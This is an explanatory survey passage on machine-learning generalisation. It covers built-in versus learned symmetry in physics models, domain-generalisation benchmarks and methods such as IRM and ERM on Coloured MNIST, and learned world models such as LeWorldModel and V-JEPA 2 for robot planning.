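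Another example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues note in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) that its developers found no benefit in equivariant layers. The developers instead used ordinary layers with *data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of the training examples, such as the same molecule rotated. But a successful system differs from its rivals in many ways, so its success cannot show what equivariance contributes.

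### A controlled comparison

Brehmer and colleagues therefore compared two similar networks on the same task. They simulated 400,000 sequences in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. Given two successive moments, each network had to predict the objects' positions at the next one. One was an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models. The other was a transformer with built-in equivariance to shifts, rotations and reflections.

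In the first series of experiments, data were practically unlimited and the computation used for training ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's throughout this range. The ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error, because its error fell in proportion to C⁻⁰·²⁶⁸, where C is the number of operations.

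However, these are theoretical operation counts. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Much of its advantage might therefore disappear for someone who pays for computing by the hour, at least until programmers improve the code.

In the second series, the researchers fixed the computing budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct data, starting from the equivalent of about 370 scenes. With little data, the ordinary network fell far behind. Augmentation closed the gap, but only when the network trained on the same examples thousands of times, with new random transformations each time. When there was enough data for the network to see each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still performed better for the same amount of computation.

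Both networks treated the surfaces in a scene as an unordered set, kept track of which surfaces belonged to the same object, and forced every object to move as a rigid body. The rigid-body rule substantially improved the results in early tests. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one symmetry in networks that already had several other assumptions built in.

Brehmer and colleagues say they cannot settle the general question, because they studied only one task and two architectures, using at most about a millionth of the computing power used for the biggest language models of the time. Their two networks improved at similar rates as computing power grew, which would keep the gap between them roughly constant. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that for models of atomic forces, the rate of improvement clearly depends on the architecture.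 If so, the gap between two designs may widen or close as scale increases.

### Force models that learn rotation from data

Training sets for interatomic potentials have grown from the hundreds of structures that NequIP used to many millions, and some recent models no longer build in rotational equivariance. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) scaled one of these, PET, to 730 million parameters in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, the best equivariant model. PET predicted materials' vibrations better than any of the four equivariant models in the comparison.

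Bigi and colleagues trained a smaller version on SPICE, a collection of drug-like molecules. Its energy errors were lower than eSEN's on all seven parts of the test set, and its force errors were lower on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data because it had to learn about rotation as well as chemistry, but each pass took less computing. The researchers estimate that the two models took about the same amount of computing in total.

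A learned symmetry is only approximate, which can affect a search for stable structures. In one of titanium's crystal forms, the atoms are arranged so symmetrically that all the forces on them cancel, although the arrangement is unstable at low temperature. An exactly equivariant model predicts zero force there, so a search that starts from this arrangement never leaves it. PET's small errors broke the symmetry, and the search moved on to a stable structure. This is useful for finding stable materials, but not for studying the symmetrical form. In such cases, Bigi and colleagues recommend forcing the model to keep the symmetry or averaging its predictions over many rotated copies of the input. They also used this averaging for their main Matbench results, though it made a significant difference to only one of the measures.

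*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tested a wide range of these models for exact symmetry. Models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, and most scored 1.000. Those without it, including the PET family, scored close to zero. They still do well on benchmarks, which is consistent with Bigi and colleagues' finding that small violations rarely change the predicted properties much. But the test shows that learning from very large data sets has not made their symmetry exact. The proposed remedy is to add more rotated copies to the training data and run the test again.

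Adding rotated copies of the training data may not be the best way to teach a symmetry. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer with an extra term in its loss. A second, small network takes a rotation and the transformer's internal description of a molecule, and predicts the transformer's description of the rotated molecule. The extra term penalises errors in this prediction, which pushes the transformer towards descriptions that change predictably with rotation. After training on one million molecules, the force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained with rotated copies alone. With four million molecules, the two methods predicted energies about equally well, but the extra term still gave better force predictions. The comparison may understate what augmentation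 can do, because it used only five passes through the data, and Brehmer and colleagues found that augmentation needed thousands to catch up.

### When each side is right

Sutton's advice works best for structure that is easy to learn. Bigi and colleagues estimated how many transformed copies of a training example a network would need to learn each symmetry of atomic forces, assuming the copies had to be about 0.1 ångström (Å) apart, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom.

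| Symmetry | Versions of each example |
|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift, in a repeating cell 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Order of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² |

A model can learn to handle twenty thousand orientations from data, especially since a large data set already contains similar groups of atoms at many angles, but no data set can cover 10³² orderings of the atoms. This explains why almost all recent models that leave rotation to be learned still build in symmetry under shifts in position and the interchangeability of atoms. In this field, "unconstrained" models drop one or two assumptions and keep the others.

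Energy conservation is another assumption worth keeping, and Bigi and colleagues know of no simple way to teach it by training on transformed copies of the data. A model that predicts forces directly, instead of deriving them from an energy, runs two to three times faster but may not conserve energy. Such models often do worse in practical calculations, even when their test errors are as low as those of energy-conserving models. The researchers recommend direct force prediction mainly for the first stage of training, or in combination with a model that conserves energy.

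Networks can learn some symmetries from the data alone. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) describes convolutional networks that sharpen coarse images of turbulent flow. Training them on more samples brought them closer to rotational equivariance, even without augmentation. The effect was stronger for flow in the middle of a channel than near its walls, probably because a wall gives the flow a preferred direction.

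Models with built-in symmetry usually outperform others when data are scarce, but there are exceptions. In *Equivariant Volumetric Grasping* (2025), an equivariant robot grasping system did best overall as the researchers cut the training data, while the other systems overfitted slightly despite data augmentation. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared built-in equivariance with augmentation in the same network, on a standard set of small molecules. The equivariant version improved faster as data were added, but with the least data the augmented version was sometimes more accurate.

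Engineers can also compromise by adding a little structure to a mostly unconstrained network. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, examined where unconstrained networks fail to learn a symmetry. They found that adding only the minimum structure needed made the networks more stable and accurate while keeping their flexibility.

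Built-in structure also helps when the data change after training. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* reports that networks of every type were less equivariant on test and out-of-distribution data than on their training data. A learned symmetry may therefore be weakest on new data, where it is most useful. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) gives an example from statistics, in which networks learn to draw samples from a family of probability distributions. A version with built-in equivariance to scale generalised better to modified families, although it did somewhat worse on the family it was trained on and so would have lost in an ordinary held-out test. The other version had probably learned the typical scale of its training family, which improved its results there and worsened them elsewhere.

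## Which methods work when the test data come from somewhere new?

Engineers can build in a symmetry or an equation only when they know in advance what will stay the same, and often they don't. For example, no equation describes how one hospital's tissue slides will differ from another's. In such cases, engineers can instead collect data from several places and try to train a system on whatever those places have in common. This is *domain generalisation*, where a *domain* is a single source of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a style of drawing.

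### How researchers build the tests

Researchers usually train a system on every domain but one and test it on the remaining domain. They repeat this with each domain in turn and average the scores. The PACS collection, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, so a system might train on the first three styles and have to classify sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that combines PACS with six other image collections. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on shifts that occur in practice. One WILDS task is to find tumours in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and another is to identify animals in pictures from camera traps in new places.

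Data from the test domain must not influence training. This is easy to get wrong because every method has settings, such as the size of each training step, which researchers normally choose by comparing scores on held-out data. If those data come from the test domain, that domain is no longer new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz complained that some researchers had published results without saying how they chose their settings. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows what is now the standard protocol. It reserves 20 per cent of each training domain for choosing between versions of a model and uses the test domain only for the final score.

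### Coloured MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), uses an artificial data set to show how ordinary training picks up a shortcut. The data set is made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape agrees with its label only 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in one training set, 80 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test set.

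| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

*Fishr* (2021) points out that a model should ideally ignore the colour and score 75 per cent on the test set. But ERM minimises the average error on the pooled training data, where colour is right 85 per cent of the time. Using shape as well doesn't help, because colour is the better guide whenever the two conflict. The colour depends only on the label, so colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25 per cent of the training images, while the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25 per cent. A network that fully minimises the average training error therefore always follows colour, and scores 10 per cent on the test set.

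Shah's networks, described in an earlier section, ignored the photographs because the digits were an easier clue. Here a network would rely on colour even if both clues were equally easy, because colour is the better predictor in the training data. A stronger correlation in training lowers test accuracy further when the correlation reverses. In a similar small simulation, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the agreement between colour and label in training to 98 per cent and reversed it in the test. ERM's test accuracy fell to 14 per cent, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85 per cent.

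The training examples that contradict a shortcut also matter. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proves a lower bound on how heavily a model will rely on a shortcut, but the bound applies only if these examples are rare enough. They must be even rarer for a faint shortcut to do similar harm to a conspicuous one.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Pooling the two training sets discards the useful information that colour's reliability changed from 90 to 80 per cent between them while shape's stayed the same. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cows, which might stand on green pasture in 80 per cent of one country's photographs and 90 per cent of another's. This variation suggests that the background is not part of what makes something a cow.

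Their method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. It treats the network as two parts, Φ, which turns an image into features, and w, which turns the features into an answer. With Rᵉ for the risk in domain e, the aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that the same w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training domain

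Suppose Φ outputs only the colour. The best classifier would then predict the label with 90 per cent confidence in the first domain and 80 per cent in the second. No single classifier w is best in both, so colour fails the condition, and so does colour combined with shape. Shape alone meets it, because the right confidence is 75 per cent in both domains.

Checking this condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each domain at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1:

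loss = Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

Φ is now the whole network, and w is a number that multiplies its output. Suppose a network predicts from colour with 85 per cent confidence. Its confidence is too low in the first domain, so raising w slightly above 1 would reduce the loss. In the second domain its confidence is too high, and lowering w would reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to w is therefore not zero in either domain, and the network incurs a penalty in both. A network that predicts from shape with 75 per cent confidence incurs no penalty.

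IRM is based on the hope that a relation that holds across the training domains is causal and will hold elsewhere, but it can check only those domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a simple linear setting, in which IRM is sure to discard the shortcuts only if there are more training domains than independent shortcut features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only shortcuts can satisfy IRM's condition. Coloured MNIST has two training domains and one shortcut, but photographs from two hospitals might differ in dozens of ways. The problem is worse for flexible networks, because a network can very nearly satisfy the condition on the training domains and still behave like one trained with ERM on sufficiently different data.

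Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) found something similar in practice in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. On Coloured MNIST, most methods in this family achieved invariance only on the training domains. On tumour slides from WILDS, enforcing invariance made the learned features worse for slides from new hospitals.

According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the IRMv1 approximation introduces further problems. It can miss the right invariance even in problems about as simple as Coloured MNIST, and can then generalise worse than ERM. It is also very sensitive to which examples are in the training sample. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another reason for the disappointing results of such methods, which is that adding a penalty to the loss can raise the ordinary training error and so reduce accuracy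 in both old and new domains. It proposes making the penalty as small as possible without raising training error. That seems unlikely to help on Coloured MNIST, where avoiding the shortcut necessarily lowers training accuracy.

### ERM against its rivals

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight of these methods under identical conditions. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across all seven collections.

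| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Held-out images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by as much as one point on average. On four collections, ERM also beat the best earlier results listed in the first version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, for example by 85.7 to 84.5 per cent on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and they note that rival methods might improve with the same changes. The 2021 version of the paper lists a competitor that did better than ERM on PACS, with 87.8 per cent.

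With settings chosen on the training domains, all nine methods scored between 51.5 and 52.0 per cent on Coloured MNIST. These scores are close to chance because they average results well above chance on two test domains with a result well below it on the third. DomainBed tests on each of the three colour domains in turn and trains on the other two. Colour usually agrees with the label in two of the domains, and the relationship is reversed in the third. When the test domain is one of the first two, colour agrees with the label only about half the time in the pooled training data, so ERM learns shape and should score about 75 per cent. When the test domain is the reversed one, ERM learns colour and should score 10 per cent. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53.3. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes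 the same pattern, with poor accuracy on the reversed domain and high accuracy on the other two.

IRM failed on the problem its inventors had built to demonstrate it, scoring 51.8 per cent. When the researchers chose settings using data from the test domain, IRM rose to 70.2 per cent and ERM only to 58.5. IRM can evidently learn to use shape, but only with the right settings. The usual procedure, which chooses settings using validation data from the training domains, picks the wrong ones because a network that follows colour scores 85 per cent on those data and one that follows shape scores 75. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a way to choose its settings is incomplete.

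Later comparisons still put ERM close to its rivals. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists accuracies on PACS of 85.5 per cent for ERM, 83.5 for IRM, and 86.2 and 86.3 for CORAL and SagNet, two of the better rivals. These figures come from earlier papers, but researchers evidently still use them as the standard to beat. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the DomainBed result with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation, and extends the question of whether methods are improving to systems that combine several kinds of input.

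Researchers also train most of these networks on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, before training them on the benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that this leaks information about the test domain, most clearly when that domain resembles ImageNet. In the 2026 table, ERM scores 97.2 per cent when photographs are the unseen style in PACS and 79.3 per cent when sketches are. Photographs may simply be easier, but the network had also already trained on photographs from ImageNet. Training from scratch would remove the leak, but collections such as PACS are too small for it.

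### Accuracy on the line

ERM's strength makes more sense given a pattern that *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documented across more than 3,000 trained models. The paper plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on ordinary test data on one axis and its accuracy on shifted data on the other. The axes were stretched near 0 and 100 per cent, so that going from 98 to 99 per cent takes up about eleven times as much space as going from 50 to 51. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

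| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | A new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

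Models generally lost accuracy on the shifted data, but by an amount predictable from their accuracy on the original data. On a plot of one accuracy against the other, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, lay on the same line as modern networks. More data from the same source, longer training and different settings only moved a model along this line. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues allows far more variation than these results show.

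If most models lie on one line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on the shifted data, anything that improves the first also improves the second. A specialised method is worth using only if it makes a model more accurate on the shifted data than other models with the same ordinary accuracy, and most of the methods in DomainBed don't seem to do this.

The WILDS tumour slides are one exception to this pattern. Models with 95 per cent accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50 per cent (chance) and 95 per cent at a new one. The variation remained after each model's results were averaged over ten training runs, so random seeds alone (the underspecification described in an earlier section) cannot explain it. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably.

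### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks that show accuracy on the line don't include the kind of shift that makes shortcuts harmful, so they cannot test for that harm. If so, the pattern is not good evidence that shortcuts are rarely a problem, even though a model that relied on them should do well in training and badly elsewhere.

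Coloured MNIST shows why. If a network follows colour on a fraction q of the images and shape on the rest, its accuracy is 75 + 10q per cent in training and 75 − 65q per cent on the reversed test set. Networks that do better in training therefore do worse in the test. If colour instead agrees with the label on 80 per cent of the test images, test accuracy becomes 75 + 5q per cent. Networks that do better in training now also do better in the test, although they depend on colour exactly as much as before. The test exposes the shortcut only if colour becomes less reliable than shape, which here means that it agrees with the label less than 75 per cent of the time.

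Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived general conditions under which a shift exposes a shortcut and checked leading benchmarks against them. Most still showed accuracy on the line. ERM may therefore have matched the specialised methods in DomainBed partly because relying on shortcuts, which those methods were built to avoid, did not lower accuracy on most of the tests. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports the researchers' advice to prefer benchmarks that do not show accuracy on the line and to be wary of averages across data sets.

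Averages can also mislead within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 to 4,200 models per task and recorded which test examples each one got right (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). They then searched for the largest part of the test set on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse, with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

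| Test data | Size of test set | Largest part with the reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Tumour slides from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Animals at a new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches in PACS | 3,929 | 250 |

For the animal photographs, the correlation was 0.89 across the whole test set but −0.77 across a selection of 1,000. The selection included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The photographs left out, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, looked more like the training data.

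A search for examples that reverse a trend will tend to find some by luck. The researchers guarded against this by testing each selection on models not used in the search. Random selections kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the effect. It is less certain that shortcuts cause it, because *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

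The finding is also weaker than some descriptions of it. In Jarvis's article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of new data. A correlation of −0.3 means that models that do better on average tend to do worse on those examples, but the best model on average need not be the worst on them.

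Specialised methods have more room to help on benchmarks built around shortcuts, but many still don't. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods that may also use a few unlabelled examples from the test domain. Most generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. Several try to make the features of different domains look alike overall, which can match up backgrounds or colours instead of objects. The paper's own method allows for a range of plausible test distributions. The paper reports gains over ERM of 38.9 per cent on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, and 49.5 per cent on CelebA, a collection of faces, but only 6.6 per cent on Coloured MNIST. These are the developers' own results, and the method has an advantage over ERM because it uses some data from the test domain.

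### CLIP and the data behind it

The clearest departure from the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data came from changing the training data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their captions on the web. Its image network and text network are trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It lost much less accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet than earlier models with similar ordinary accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes CLIP's robustness as comparable to that of humans, and notes that other models trained on images and text also had this robustness.

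CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might have explained its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the form of the loss as the main explanation. Switching the training images from ImageNet to YFCC, a more varied collection of online photographs, changed robustness substantially. The paper concluded that robustness depends mostly on the choice of training data, and that captions help mainly because they make it easy to assemble a large and varied collection.

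Varied training data might help by teaching a model something general about objects, or by including examples of the supposedly new domain. A sketch of a dog is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but may not be for one trained on images from the web, which include many sketches.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how well CLIP handles a style of image missing from its training data. The researchers sorted a large web collection by style. One set contained about 57 million natural images, and another about 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They trained CLIP on natural images alone and compared it with CLIP trained on random samples of the same size, in which an estimated 8 to 14 per cent of the images were renditions. CLIP did much worse on renditions when it was trained without them, at every scale tested. Replacing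 some of the natural images with renditions greatly improved its results on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles therefore came from having seen those styles in training.

Training on examples from the new domain is still a practical way to make a system robust. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a few. But this doesn't help with a domain that nobody thought to include.

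Training on many kinds of shortcut may help models handle new kinds, but it can also make them less accurate on ordinary data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, with 7 and 11 billion parameters. It varied the number of kinds of shortcut in the training examples and tested the models on kinds absent from training. As the number of kinds in training rose, both models became more accurate on the unseen shortcuts and less accurate on ordinary images, perhaps because shortcuts had been helping them there. Coloured MNIST shows the same trade-off. A network that switches from using colour to using shape gains 65 percentage points on the reversed test set but loses 10 on data like those it was trained on.

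## What is a learned world model, and why should it help in new situations?

The methods in the previous section look for something that stays the same when the data change. For an agent, a good candidate is how its environment responds to its actions. Pushing a cup moves it the same way whether the aim is to clear the table or to lay it. A learned world model is trained to predict these responses. In its simplest form, it estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. A *policy* instead maps a state directly to an action.

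### A moved goal

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left square of a three-by-three grid and can move up, down, left or right. A move into the edge leaves it where it is. In training, the goal is always the top right square, and the agent memorises a policy of going right along the bottom row, then up. If someone moves the goal to the top left, the agent still walks to the top right, because the memorised policy depends only on which square the agent is in.

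Another agent has learned what each move does in each square, which is 9 × 4 = 36 facts. None of them depends on the goal. This agent can try all 16 sequences of two moves in its model, find that only "up, up" ends in the top left square, and go there without further training.

A policy can also take the goal as an input, but then it must give the right action for every pair of square and goal. A ten-by-ten grid has 9,900 such pairs but only 400 facts about moves. A neural network can guess the right actions for pairs that were missing from training, but how well it does so depends on its inductive bias. A planner can work out the right actions for those pairs from the model.

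The model helps less if the effects of actions change. If someone puts a wall between two squares, the agent will plan a route through it. But the wall changes only two of the 36 facts, one for each direction, so an agent that corrects its model after hitting the wall can soon plan routes that work again.

### Learning a model and planning with it

A robot usually gets camera images rather than a list of squares, so it must learn what to treat as the state as well as how the state changes. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that learns both. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, using recordings of images and actions without rewards or task descriptions.

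An *encoder* network compresses each image, which contains about 150,000 numbers, into a state zₜ of 192 numbers. A *predictor* network takes the state and the action aₜ and predicts the next state. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

loss = ‖predicted zₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × penalty

where zₜ₊₁ is the encoder's output for the next recorded image. The penalty prevents a failure called collapse, explained below.

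To use the model, someone supplies a picture of the goal. The system then plans as follows:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw 300 random sequences of actions.
3. Use the predictor to compute a rollout for each sequence, and measure the distance between its last state and the goal state.
4. Keep the 30 sequences that end closest to the goal, and draw 300 new ones that resemble them.
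5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then carry out the resulting plan, take a new image and start again.

In Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the planner runs 30 rounds, testing a total of 9,000 sequences of five predictions each in under a second. Sampling is necessary because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Even the small grid has over a million sequences of ten moves. Sampling may miss the best plan, and it works less well when there are many possible actions.

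Errors also accumulate in long plans, because each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one. Frequent replanning limits this by regularly replacing the predicted state with a new observation. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats one-step prediction and many-step simulation as separate levels of capability, since a model can predict one step well without being usable for longer simulations.

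### Pixels, control and representations

World models differ in what they predict. Some generate the next video frame, pixel by pixel. People can inspect the result, and any video can serve as training data. But the model must use capacity on details that nobody can predict and that rarely affect a decision, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Planning is also slow when the model must generate a video for every candidate action.

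Other designs compress observations into a smaller, or *latent*, state and use the model to train an agent. According to the survey *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber showed in 2018 that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations generated by such a model. The Dreamer series developed this approach. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a designed sequence of lessons. It learned its internal state mainly by reconstructing what it observed, and much less from rewards.

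Dreamer trains a policy on rollouts from its world model, then uses that policy to choose actions without searching for a plan each time. If the goal moved, the agent would need more practice inside the model to learn a new policy, but it might not need any new experience of the real environment.

A third design is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), proposed in 2022 by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who doubts that a system trained only on text can gain a grounded understanding of the physical world. A JEPA predicts the encoder's representation of the next observation rather than the observation itself. Training therefore favours an encoder that keeps what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and drops the rest. LeWorldModel is a JEPA, and its errors reflect this. Its prediction error rose sharply when Maes and colleagues made objects jump to random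 places in a video, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object suddenly changed colour.

Predictable details are not always the useful ones, though. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Maes and colleagues trained small networks to estimate physical quantities from LeWorldModel's state. The estimates of the gripper's position had a correlation of 0.998 with the true values, but the estimates of its angle had a correlation of only 0.21. The correlation for the angle rose to 0.92 when they used the representation of DINO-WM, a rival model whose encoder had already been trained on about 124 million images. A planner that uses LeWorldModel's state therefore has little information about how the gripper is turned.

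### Preventing collapse

A JEPA can reduce its prediction error to zero without learning anything. If the encoder gives every image the same representation, say a list of zeros, the predictor only has to output zeros. This failure, called *representational collapse*, makes the model useless for planning, because every sequence of actions appears to end exactly at the goal. A model that predicts pixels does not have this problem, since it can't change the images it has to match.

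One way to prevent collapse is to use a frozen encoder from another system, as DINO-WM does. The predictor then has fixed targets, but the model can only use the information that encoder preserves. Another way is to compute the targets with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the main encoder's past weights. Training cannot reduce the error by moving the targets towards the predictions, because it does not adjust this copy directly. Researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why this prevents collapse.

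LeWorldModel instead uses a penalty that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in every direction. If the representations collapse and become identical, they have no spread, so the penalty is large. Checking the shape of a distribution in 192 dimensions is hard, so the method projects the representations onto 1,024 random lines and checks each line separately. A distribution that is Gaussian along every possible line is also Gaussian as a whole.

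LeWorldModel is simpler to tune because its loss has only one adjustable weight, λ. PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learned its encoder from scratch, had six, and trying ten values for each in every combination would take a million training runs. LeWorldModel also did better than PLDM and DINO-WM on Push-T and planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

LeWorldModel did worse than both on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that a 192-dimensional Gaussian is a poor fit for such a simple environment. But they could recover the dot's position just as well from LeWorldModel's state as from PLDM's, so the problem may be in the predictor or the planner.

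These results do not show that the model works in new situations, because each test used a starting image from the recorded data and a goal image from later in the same recording. Learned world models often fail on the new combinations in the AnyGoal tests.

### Robots in unfamiliar laboratories

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that a learned world model transfers to a new place. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the representation of the missing parts. The videos came without separate data on anyone's actions, so the model could not yet predict the effects of an action.

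The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Franka robot arms. Each action was a list of seven numbers that gave the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The training error covered predictions one and two steps ahead, which taught the predictor to work from its own output. The recordings included failed attempts, and the researchers used no labels for the task or its success.

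Assran and colleagues tested the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on Franka arms in two laboratories that were absent from the robot data. It planned much as LeWorldModel does, but carried out only one action before planning again. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded actions, and with Cosmos, a model that generates video. The table gives success rates in per cent, based on ten attempts per task in each laboratory. They report results for Cosmos only in the second laboratory.

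| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Move a held cup | 15 | 75 | – | 60 |
| Move a held box | 70 | 75 | – | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

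V-JEPA 2-AC chose each action in 16 seconds, while Cosmos took four minutes and tested only a tenth as many candidates. This difference is a practical reason to predict representations, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, instead of pixels.

The comparison with Octo supports planning over imitation, but does not show that planning alone made the difference. Octo did not lack robot data, since it had learned from over a million recorded robot movements before the researchers trained it further on the same robot collection. But the two systems had different encoders, and only V-JEPA 2-AC's had trained on a million hours of video. The figures are also rough because each average comes from only 20 attempts. Oddly, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. This may be because people broke the longer task into three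 stages and supplied a goal picture for each.

The new laboratories also had a lot in common with the training data. The arm was the same type, and the researchers kept each action below about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in training. The model had to infer from the image which way the arm would move, and it made errors when the camera did not show the robot's base. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked. In domain generalisation research, this would count as using the test domain to choose settings. The experiment is good evidence that a world model can cope with a new room and new objects without further training, although the researchers had to position the camera and limit the arm's movements to suit the model.

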